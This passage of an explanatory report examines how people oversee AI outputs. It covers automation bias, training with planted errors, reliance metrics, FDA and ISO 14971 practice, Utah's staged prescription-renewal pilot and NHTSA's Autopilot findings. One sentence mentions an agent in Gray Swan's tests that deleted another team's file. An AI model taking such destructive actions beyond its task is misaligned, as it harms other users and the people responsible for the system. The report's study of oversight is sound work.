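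This result is much too weak to show that AI literacy backfires, although it has attracted attention for suggesting that it does. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no reliable connection with overestimation. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may overrate their test scores too. A correlation of this kind can't show what would happen if someone taught the participants who rated their knowledge lower more about AI.

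Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues that found the opposite correlation. Clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Asking people how well they know AI is therefore an unreliable way for an employer to select overseers, because their answers have no consistent relation to what they will do.

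### Practice with failures

Practice lets people rehearse the decisions they will have to make at work. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school that combined practice with some explanation. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learnt how LLMs work and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then did exercises in small groups. In each exercise, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked further questions if necessary.

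Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils. To give an invented example, a prompt might ask why an object floats without mentioning that the water is salty.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
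|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The follow-up questions are the most encouraging result because they show pupils acting on a poor answer, not just rejecting it. The workshop also made pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers depend more on whether the prompt had been good or poor. It is less clear whether pupils got better at recognising poor prompts. They accepted fewer of them, but the difference between the workshop's effects on good and poor prompts was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act when they noticed a problem, which people often fail to do even when they expect an error.

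The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomising individual pupils, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. They also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, which would have made the workshop group's results look better if they were weaker pupils. The pupils learnt to deal with poor answers caused by poor questions, but the study did not examine whether they would catch a false statement in response to a good question, which is what the SNAP caseworker has to do.

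The clearest experiments on that kind of error are much older and did not involve chatbots. In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to manage a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, identified the fault and proposed a repair. The students first spent a session learning to find and fix faults by hand. The researchers then told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During the practice runs, the aid worked perfectly for about half of the students. It missed two faults out of ten for the others, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew.

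In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard that this could happen, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such a failure. Each group had only about a dozen people, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is also hard to attribute to ignorance, since both groups had received the same warning.

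At the end of the test, the aid raised the alarm correctly but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had practised with missed alarms did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

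Bahner and colleagues regard this as partly good news, because people can distrust one function of a system and still trust the others. It also makes more work for whoever designs the training, because a radiologist who has practised only with bleeds that the software missed may be no better prepared for a harmless shadow that it flags as a bleed with 95% probability.

Two years later, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, repeated the exercise with 88 students and a similar aid. All the students had learnt to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test of this. Half saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail.

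Five of the eleven people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had called up all the data they needed to refute it, but four of those five could not correctly report afterwards what the data had shown. These four had checked the data without taking it in. An instruction to "always verify the output" would not have helped them, because they would have sincerely said that they had.

These results qualify the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote that review, and his own laboratory had shown that the right training could reduce the bias considerably, at least for the failures it covered and for a couple of hours.

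### What to put in a course

The spacecraft students could reject a wrong diagnosis because they could make the right one. The Estonian students often could not solve the puzzles, so their doubts didn't help them much. Training on an AI system therefore has to start with people who can do the task, or at least check it, without the system. The caseworkers might spend an hour on the SNAP deduction rules before anyone opens the chatbot, because a caseworker who doesn't know that age affects deductions won't notice when the chatbot's answer leaves it out.

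The next part of the training should cover what this particular system gets right as well as what it gets wrong. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons describe the types of task where an LLM is reliable and outperforms people. The Pakistani trials give an example of useful detail. LUMS reports that physicians did better than the model in 31% of the cases. According to Qazi, these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed. Physicians who know this can concentrate on warning signs and the patient's circumstances, and accept more of the model's other output.

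Training should consist mostly of practice on realistic outputs, with feedback on each decision. Participants need to see every kind of failure that matters in their job, since experience with one may not carry over to another. For the benefits chatbot, the exercises could include a rule with an outdated age limit, a correct rule applied to the wrong client, an invented source and an incorrect sum. They should also include correct answers that look surprising. The caseworkers in the SNAP study ignored a good deal of help even from a chatbot that was always right, and training that corrects only over-reliance would make this worse.

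Deciding how many of the practice outputs should be wrong is difficult. In the benefits office, where one draft in 200 contains an error, four out of five batches of 40 ordinary drafts would contain no errors. A reviewer would need to check 2,000 drafts to see ten errors, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each, so the trainer has to add some. If 20 of the 40 drafts are wrong, the reviewer can see plenty of errors in two hours, but she may return to work expecting half of all drafts to be wrong.

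One solution is to use the error-rich batch to teach what mistakes look like, tell participants that the real error rate is far lower, and finish with a longer run in which mistakes are rare. That longer run is closer to what the spacecraft students experienced, with nine correct alarms before the first miss. None of these studies compared different proportions of errors, so trainers will have to test this approach themselves.

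Participants should also practise what to do when they suspect an output is wrong. In the French workshop, this meant asking another question or rewriting the prompt. A reviewer might open the claimant's file at the relevant page, and a radiologist might ask a colleague for a second reading. Participants may look at the evidence without taking it in, so the trainer can have them write down what they find before they accept or reject the output. For example, a reviewer might have to note the claimant's income from the payslip.

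The provider is in the best position to supply the exercises, because it has collected real errors while testing the system. A hospital or benefits office would need months to gather its own, and would find only the errors somebody had noticed. But the provider can't release the deployer's staff for an afternoon of training, and it doesn't know the local rules and habits that determine whether a mistake matters. The most practical arrangement is for the provider to supply right and wrong outputs with an explanation of each, and for the deployer to add local cases and run the sessions.

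### How long it lasts

There is very little evidence on how quickly the effects of such training fade. The Estonian students solved their puzzles straight after reading the text, and the French pupils took their test two days after the workshop. Neither study tested participants again weeks or months later.

Reichenbach and colleagues followed some of their participants through two hours of work. Students who had seen the aid fail at the start trusted it much less afterwards, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for their trust to recover. Yet they kept checking throughout the two hours, looking at 97% of the data they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had not yet seen a failure. So users can keep checking a system even after they trust it again. Two hours in a laboratory are still a poor guide to a year of work in which a radiologist sees thousands of scans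 alongside other duties, or a benefits reviewer gets through 20 correct drafts in a morning.

No study here supports a yearly refresher or any other fixed interval. Some events make retraining necessary regardless of when staff were last trained. After the provider replaces the model, staff may look for mistakes that the new version no longer makes and miss the ones it does. A change in the benefit rules has a similar effect, because an answer that was right last month may now be wrong. Staff also need new practice when they start using another function of the system, because learning to check the chatbot's answers about eligibility does not necessarily prepare them to check the letters it drafts.

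Between such events, an organisation can decide how often to repeat the practice by measuring how well reviewers still catch errors. Suppose 30 reviewers each check ten wrong drafts, mixed with right ones, at the end of the course and catch 240 of the 300 errors. A month later they catch 234 in a fresh set, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After three months they catch 195. The office should then repeat the practice between one and three months after the course, provided the reviewers have not also started to reject more of the right drafts.

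If reviewers learn immediately which errors they missed, each of these checks also serves as a short refresher. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 80% of the students without experience of failures missed the first fault that the aid failed to report, but only 22% missed the second. After one real failure, they did almost as well as the students who had practised. A benefits office might therefore gain more from 20 minutes of practice every month than from a full day once a year, although nobody has yet compared the two.

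## Testing whether users understand

A hospital can give its radiologists a good manual, a careful interface and an afternoon of practice, and still not know whether they understand the head-scan software. Its records usually won't show this. An attendance list proves that someone was in the room, and a signature under the instructions for use mainly helps to assign blame later. Asking staff to rate their own understanding is at least more relevant, but self-ratings did not predict behaviour among the French pupils Clerc and colleagues studied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, similarly warns that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them without relying on it appropriately.

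To learn more, the hospital or the provider has to give users a task that they can get wrong.

### Questions, predictions and planted errors

Questions about stated facts test whether users *know* a system's limits, but their wording matters a lot. A radiologist who has read nothing has at least an even chance of correctly answering "Is the software less reliable on scans with streaks?" because the question suggests its answer. "What would you do differently if the scan had streaks?" is harder to answer by guessing. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to test this kind of knowledge with open-ended, neutrally worded questions.

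If many users can't answer the test questions, that is enough to show that the manual or the training has failed. Correct answers are much weaker evidence that it worked, because users may not act on what they know. The same guidance describes test users of a blood glucose meter who had read the warning about infection and understood the risk, but still skipped the disinfectant wipe because "that's just not how I do it".

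In a test of *predicting*, users see a set of cases and say which ones the system will get right. SNAP caseworkers might see 20 questions from clients, ten of which the chatbot answers wrongly. A caseworker who marks eight of those ten as doubtful, along with three of the ten that the chatbot gets right, has a *d′* of about 1.4. The tester can ask before showing the chatbot's answers, to find out whether she knows which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, or afterwards, to find out whether she can judge a particular answer. Either way, she has been told to look for errors and has time to do it, so the result can't show whether she would look for them when she is busy at work.

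A tester can measure *acting* only by seeding errors, which means deliberately placing mistakes in the system's output. Users do their normal job, and the tester counts what they accept, check and overrule. This is the most informative of the three tests, but it takes the most work because someone has to prepare realistic cases with known answers. It covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include, and it doesn't show why a user failed. A radiologist who accepts a false "no bleed" but can explain the problem with streaks needs different help from one who has never heard of it, so this test works best together with the other two.

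### Counting both errors

The results of such a test come down to three fractions:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs followed}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

$$\text{appropriate reliance} = \frac{\text{right outputs followed} + \text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

A test that contains only wrong outputs can measure only over-reliance, so a user who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The test also has to include correct outputs, preferably some that look suspicious.

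The third fraction cannot replace the other two, because it depends on how many outputs are wrong. If 1% are wrong, someone who follows every output without checking has 99% appropriate reliance and 100% over-reliance. If a provider reported only appropriate reliance, this person would look like an excellent overseer despite catching no errors.

The formula counts agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance even when the user would have made the same mistake alone, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed before seeing the software's "no bleed". *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measures that avoid this by comparing the user's answers before and after the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two of them. Relative AI reliance is how often users who were wrong at first switch to the right answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance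 is how often users who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

These measures require users to answer before seeing the AI's advice, as in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. Answering first may change how people treat the advice, so the measures suit products that already work that way. For other products, the tester can have a comparable group do the same cases without the AI. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, so a provider does best to publish the raw counts and let others calculate the measures they need.

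### A test of the head-scan software

Suppose the provider of the head-scan software wants to know whether radiologists understand version 4.2 well enough. The numbers in this example are invented.

The provider gets staff lists from 12 hospitals that plan to use the software and draws 60 radiologists at random, including some who mostly work nights. None of them works for the provider or helped to develop the software. They receive the normal training and take the test two weeks later. Emergency clinicians also read the software's results, but they need a separate test because their training and task are different.

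The provider tests whether users understand the two limits that could do most harm. The software misses bleeds on scans with streaks, and it sometimes flags harmless calcium deposits as bleeds. It also has no test results for children, so no one can seed a test with realistic examples of its errors on their scans. The provider instead asks the radiologist what they would do with a six-year-old's scan.

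Each radiologist reads 40 scans with the software's results. Ten of the results are wrong: six missed bleeds on scans with streaks and four false flags. The test uses mistakes that version 4.2 actually made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The 30 right results include eight correct "no bleed" results on scans with streaks, so a radiologist can't do well by distrusting the software on every scan with streaks. Specialists have established the right answer for each scan from later scans and patient records. Another 60 radiologists read the same scans without the software.

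During the test, participants sit at an ordinary workstation, with phone calls and a queue of scans. They know they are testing the software but not how many of its results are wrong. The manual is within reach, but nobody tells them to open it.

The provider sets the pass mark before the test. A radiologist passes if she catches at least five of the six missed bleeds, rejects at least three of the four false flags and follows at least 28 of the 30 correct results. The product passes if the 95% confidence interval for the share of radiologists who would pass lies entirely above 80%. With 60 participants, at least 55 must pass.

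In the test, 51 do.

| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 right results | 1,746 | 54 |
| 600 wrong results | 72 | 528 |

Over-reliance is 12%, under-reliance 3% and appropriate reliance about 95%. The product fails because the confidence interval for its result of 51 out of 60 starts at about 73%, which is below the target, although the result itself (85%) is above it. The same percentage among 300 radiologists would have been enough.

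The provider now has to find out why radiologists followed wrong results. Of the 72 they followed, 54 were missed bleeds on scans with streaks, or 15% of all the missed bleeds in the test. Radiologists without the software overlooked 8% of the same bleeds, so the software seems to account for about half of these errors and the difficulty of the scans for the rest. Seven of the nine radiologists who failed the test failed on these scans. In interviews afterwards, five of the seven could say that streaks make a "no bleed" result unreliable, but they had opened the result before reading the scan.

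A bolder warning in the manual would probably not help those five, because they already knew the information in it. The provider instead changes the interface to hide the result on scans with streaks until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. It then tests the new version with different radiologists and different scans. The FDA is similarly strict about medical devices. If users make errors on critical tasks, the manufacturer must supply test data showing that its change works, rather than just promise more training or better instructions.

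The provider also has to report every attempt. If exactly 80% of all radiologists would pass, the product has about a 1% chance of meeting the mark by luck. Running ten such tests and publishing only the best one would raise that chance to about 11%.

### What a perfect result proves

Suppose every participant in the next test passes. The provider can then calculate an upper limit for the share of users who would fail, in the same way as for the error rate of a system that makes no errors in testing. If *n* randomly chosen users all pass, the limit at 95% confidence is:

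$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Users tested, all of whom pass | Failure rate could be as high as | Among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | about 181,000 people |
| 59 | 5.0% | about 50,000 people |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 10,000 people |

Testing 299 people takes serious work, and even if all of them pass, 10,000 other people could still fail. A provider would need to test about three million users in this way to show that fewer than one in a million would fail. It could rule out failure completely only by testing everyone, and the result would hold only for the day of the test.

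The same formula applies to the errors one person catches. A radiologist who catches all ten errors planted to test her might still miss up to 26% of similar errors. An employer could reasonably certify her as competent on that evidence, even though it doesn't prove much about her.

All of these bounds assume that the provider draws its test users at random from the people who will use the product, and that test users behave as they would at work. Volunteers break the first assumption, since people who agree to test new software are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The second is harder to satisfy, because test users know that someone is watching, have only one job to do, and were trained recently. They also see many more errors than they would at work, where wrong outputs are so rare that people stop looking for them. The FDA warns of participants who are "unrealistically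 well trained, capable, or careful". These differences all tend to make users perform better in the test than at work, so the true failure rate may be higher than the calculated limit.

### How medical-device regulators do it

Medical device regulators have worked on this problem for longer than AI regulators, and the FDA's 2016 guidance is fairly demanding about how realistic the tests are. Participants must use the final design. They should receive about the same training as real users, then have a gap before the test, because people forget. The gap may be an hour or more than a day. Participants may consult the instructions, but the tester must not tell them to. The tester watches what they do and interviews them afterwards, but can't rely on the interviews alone, because people may make several errors without noticing any.

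The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The FDA wants this test to find and explain design flaws, and explicitly not to measure how often errors occur. Fifteen participants would be too few to measure that well. By the formula above, 15 flawless results are compatible with a failure rate of 18%, which seems alarming for an infusion pump. The FDA bases the number on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people try a piece of software and then drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never fewer than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 added only about two percentage points to the average.

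Testing with 15 people is a fairly efficient way to find common flaws. If a confusing button trips up one user in three, the tester will almost certainly see it. A problem that affects one user in ten has about a 21% chance of not appearing at all, and one that affects one in a hundred will usually go unseen. Studies with the statistical power of clinical trials would need hundreds or thousands of participants, according to an estimate in slides on the FDA's reasoning published by the US National Academies. A provider who cites the FDA's minimum as proof that users understand its product is therefore using it for a purpose the FDA did not intend.

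For medicines sold without a prescription, the FDA does ask companies to measure how often people understand the label. *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) tells companies to choose the label's most important messages and set a target for each in advance, with a higher target where a misunderstanding would do more harm. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate must then exceed the target, a rule borrowed for the head-scan test. Participants answer questions about invented people, for example whether Sally, who is pregnant, may take the drug. Because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, the tester follows it with an open question.

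The sample must also include enough people who read poorly, and the company has to test their reading because years of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads. The same kind of test would suit a chatbot that people consult at home about a rash. The provider could ask 400 ordinary people, including weak readers, what they would do after the chatbot called a spreading rash harmless. But the FDA points out that such studies "do not predict consumer behavior", and it often expects a separate study of how people actually use the drug.

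The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices would have manufacturers who rely on information to control a risk show that users can "both find and apply the information", not just publish it. It also describes reader studies, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the AI. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency had made finalising this guidance a priority for the next 12 months, so for now it remains a draft.

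The FDA has finalised rules on how much of this evidence manufacturers must submit. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public FDA briefing, gives the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If an update changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, users or labelling, the manufacturer has to submit only a conclusion and a short summary.

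That makes sense for a better algorithm with the same weak spots. But an update can also move the weak spots without changing the interface. A manufacturer could then reasonably be expected to change the labelling, and the short summary would no longer be enough. This works only if the manufacturer has looked for new weak spots.

### Users change with use

A test before release measures people who are new to the system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 addressed the possibility that users' behaviour changes with experience. It proposes measuring four separate effects.

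Suppose that six months after the head-scan software arrives, researchers compare four randomly assigned groups of radiologists on the same day:

| Experience with the software | Bleeds found |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 80% |
| Uses it today for the first time | 88% |
| Has used it for six months | 83% |
| Has used it for six months, but not today | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, here 8 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the change as people get used to the software, here a loss of 5 points. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, a gain of 3 points, which is what the hospital gets in the long run. A test on the first day would have overstated this long-run gain by 5 points. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the software with people who never had it. Here it is −4 points, so the radiologists have become worse at reading scans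 without the software.

Habituation can also be positive, if users gradually learn when to trust the system. A hospital that measured only the overall effect could not tell whether a tool had been mediocre from the start or was good but people had stopped checking it, and the two problems call for different remedies.

To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the AI throughout the trial and others never, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. Many trials instead switch the AI on and off at random from case to case, but a doctor who used the AI for the last patient may handle the next one differently even without it, which would distort the comparison. Wang and Baiocchi's design has so far been tried in simulations, and it assumes an algorithm that stays the same and gives a single recommendation, while most LLMs do neither.

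The skilling effect matters for understanding because a user who can no longer do a task has trouble checking whether the system did it properly. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, show one way to measure this. They had 704 people practise fractions with an LLM assistant and then take a test without it. Feedback on how much help participants had requested, and what this meant for their learning, roughly halved the odds that they asked for complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a right answer in the unaided test (odds ratio 1.51). Practice scores alone would not have shown whether anyone had learnt to do fractions. A hospital could similarly test its radiologists every few months by having them read a small set of old scans without the software.

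### After release

Once people are using the system, the provider and the deployer can collect data from real work. This avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong.

Logs can record how long a user looked at a case and whether she opened the source. A two-second approval of a difficult scan is a bad sign, but a two-minute approval may only mean that the user was interrupted. Opening the source doesn't show that she understood it, since some of the spacecraft students called up all the data they needed without taking it in. If staff learn that the hospital counts opened documents, they can also open documents without reading them.

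Override rates, the share of outputs that users reject, are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose that 4% of the software's outputs are wrong. One ward rejects 75% of the wrong outputs and none of the right ones, so its override rate is 3%. Another ward rejects 3% of all outputs at random, so it has the same override rate but catches only 3% of the wrong outputs.

Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. If an update cuts the share of wrong results to 1%, the override rate in the careful ward falls from 3% to 0.75%, and a manager might conclude that its radiologists have stopped paying attention. The override rate becomes useful when specialists re-examine a random sample of both accepted and rejected outputs, because the hospital can then estimate over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

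Incident reports are biased towards errors that somebody noticed. If a radiologist accepts the software's false "no bleed" result and the patient recovers, nobody files a report. The number of reports can rise because the software got worse or because a training course taught staff what to report. Under-reliance hardly appears in the reports. Reports still help the provider discover kinds of failure it had not thought of, which it can then include in its next test.

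Organisations can also keep seeding errors during normal work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes such exercises, mainly to detect over-reliance, and notes that in theory they could also test for under-reliance. In the benefits office, planting two wrong drafts a week among each reviewer's 200 would give about a hundred observations per reviewer each year under real workloads. The office has to ensure that no planted error reaches a claimant, and it needs to vary the errors so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them. Reviewers who know about the drills may check more carefully, which makes the measurement slightly less accurate but benefits claimants.

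Repeating the old test after a model update can overstate or understate how well users understand the new version. Users may do well because they remember the cases. If the new version no longer makes the old mistakes, the test measures whether users watch for errors that no longer occur and leaves out the new ones. Before retesting users, the provider therefore has to find out where the new version fails and build new cases from those failures.

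Companies that build on someone else's LLM may not know when it changes. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices based on generative AI and monitor them after release. The law firm Katten notes in its summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, that manufacturers may have to monitor the foundation model as well as their own. For the Los Angeles benefits chatbot, that could mean running a fixed set of SNAP questions every night and retesting caseworkers when the pattern of wrong answers shifts, even if the supplier hasn't announced an update.

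## Dealing with the risks that users' understanding does not cover

Five of the radiologists who failed the invented test of the head-scan software already knew that streaks make a "no bleed" result unreliable, so telling them again would have achieved little. Safety engineers expect this problem and treat informing the user as a last resort, for risks they cannot deal with in the product itself.

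ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management, sets the order of measures for medical devices. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that the preferred option is a design in which the hazardous situation cannot occur, such as equipment whose high-voltage parts nobody can touch. If that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures that make harm less likely or less severe, and information comes last. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, counts a pop-up warning that two prescribed drugs reinforce each other as information, just like a manual or a training course, so moving a warning from the manual to the screen doesn't make it a protective measure. Article 9 of the AI Act sets much the same order for high-risk systems, with information and training for deployers at the end.

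Engineers have disagreed about how far informing users reduces risk. Under the 2012 European edition of the standard, manufacturers could not count any risk reduction from information they gave to users. Under the current edition, from 2019, they can use "information for safety" to control risk, but they have to verify that it works. The accompanying guidance separates instructions about what to do or avoid from disclosure of the remaining risk, which doesn't count as control. For example, "Performance may vary with image quality" is disclosure, while the instruction "Read the whole scan before opening the result" could reduce risk, if tests show that radiologists follow it.

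### The order applied to the streaks

In the earlier example, the software gave 878 "no bleed" results per 1,000 scans with streaks, and 23 of them were wrong. The provider could remove this hazard by preventing the software from clearing any scan with streaks. The software would still flag suspected bleeds, but it would display "cannot rule out a bleed" on all other scans with streaks. This would eliminate the 23 false all-clears, but also the 855 correct ones.

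Switching the software off for these scans would be simpler, but radiologists might then miss more bleeds overall. In the invented test, the software missed 23 bleeds per 1,000 scans. Radiologists missed 15% of these when they used the software and 8% when they worked without it, so switching it off would help them find about 1.6 more. But the software correctly flags the other 77 bleeds. If radiologists find just 3% of those only because of the flags, switching it off would make them miss about 2.3 more.

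Removing only the all-clear also leaves some risk. If the software recognises streaks on nine scans out of ten, it will still show two or three of the 23 false results. Radiologists may also learn that a scan without a flag is nearly always harmless and treat "cannot rule out a bleed" as an all-clear. The provider can protect against this by hiding the software's output until the radiologist has recorded her own reading, or by sending the scan to a second reader who can't see the first reading. The warning in the manual then has to cover only the remaining risk.

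### Blocking, checking and undoing

Nobody has tested the head-scan software on children. The provider can have the software read the patient's age from the scan file and refuse to analyse a child's scan, rather than rely on every night-shift doctor to remember this limit. Other limits can be handled with just an extra question. If the SNAP chatbot asks for the client's age and disability status before it answers a question about medical deductions, the caseworker no longer has to notice that these details matter. Blocking is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, partly because people can rephrase a request that it refuses.

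Blanchard and colleagues distinguish measures that change how users respond from measures that improve the output before users see it, such as tying answers to a verified knowledge base. In the benefits office, an ordinary program could recalculate each claimant's income and hold back any draft with a different total. This would catch some errors before the reviewer saw them, but she would still have to find the rest. The same review describes an experiment in which members of the public who used leading models for medical questions identified conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their usual resources.

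Some errors matter less if people can undo them, so fewer outputs need a careful check when reversal is easy. The agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file would have done little damage if the storage system had kept deleted files for 30 days. But somebody has to notice the error first. A claimant who doesn't know she was entitled to a benefit won't appeal, and a patient with an untreated bleed may die before anyone looks at the scan again.

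### Loosening oversight in stages

At launch, a provider may not know how much supervision a system needs. It can have a person approve everything at first and reduce that oversight as evidence accumulates. Utah takes this approach in a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. The pilot also limits the system's scope to renewals of those drugs.

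According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state grants exceptions of this kind for a limited, supervised period, and the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement. The office stresses that an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

Patients don't need to understand the AI's limits while a physician checks each renewal in real time. The evidence from the first stage is fairly thin, though. If the physicians find no errors for the first 250 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and 1,250 patients without an error would lower that upper limit to 0.24%. Both figures assume that the physicians catch every error. They may miss some, because they are as exposed to automation bias as any other overseers, and if they catch only half, both upper limits double.

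The first 250 patients may also be easy ones. If one patient in 250 has developed a condition that makes the usual drug unsafe, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 250 has it. A provider that copies this design should therefore loosen oversight only after the system has handled a set number of difficult cases, not just a set number of patients.

Reviewing decisions afterwards would make sense for a mild skin cream, since a patient can usually stop using it if her skin becomes irritated, but it would be a poor safeguard for a drug that can do serious harm in one dose. Once these reviews end, a provider might check only a weekly sample, which could miss new errors. If a software update raises the error rate to 5% and the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, there is a 36% chance that she sees no errors in the first week. After an important update, it would be safer to return to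 approving every prescription for a while.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Driver assistance is an unusually well-documented example of what can happen when a company relies on users to respect a system's limits. Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver had to supervise it constantly.

Tesla warned drivers in its manuals that the cars could not drive themselves, as Fortune (2025) reports. When drivers switched Autopilot on, the screen displayed instructions to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, according to a summary of Tesla's legal arguments by Quimbee, a legal-education site. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes Autosteer as designed for controlled-access highways (motorways), unless it is working with a separate city-streets feature. The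 car also monitored whether drivers were engaged. Tesla's warnings were clearer and more specific than "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency analysed 956 crashes and set aside 489 that were unrelated or had too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the car hit something in front of it that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched Autosteer off.

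NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows that many of the drivers were inattentive. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with good enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of 135 incidents, drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Yet they had met the car's criteria for an engaged driver, so a driver could satisfy the monitoring without watching the road.

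NHTSA put much of the blame on the design. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving, but its checks on drivers' attention were weaker than other manufacturers'. Autosteer switched off if a driver corrected the steering, which could discourage drivers from taking part. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. It concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do led to foreseeable misuse. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role.

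The crash files cannot show what each driver believed, and some drivers may have known the limits and looked away anyway. The files also don't show whether driving with Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it, because Tesla did not receive data on every crash. But they are strong evidence that many drivers did not stay attentive despite both the warnings and the checks.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the update gave some cars larger alerts, placed higher on the screen. It also made the attention checks stricter just after activation and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. Drivers could also choose a setting under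 which a sudden steering correction switched off the cruise control along with Autosteer, so that the car slowed and they noticed they were in charge.

Most of these changes were protective measures, which are better than more prominent warnings in a manual. But none of them stopped drivers from using Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for. The new setting was also off by default on cars already sold, and drivers could turn it off, even while driving. Testers found that covering the cabin camera made no difference to when the warnings began.

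NHTSA had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars when it opened a review of the remedy in April 2024 (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). We can't tell from that count whether the update helped without knowing how far the cars were driven. NHTSA does not appear to have published the review's conclusion yet. By the end of 2025, almost 99% of the recalled cars had the update (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)).

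### The Florida verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) reports that McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much."

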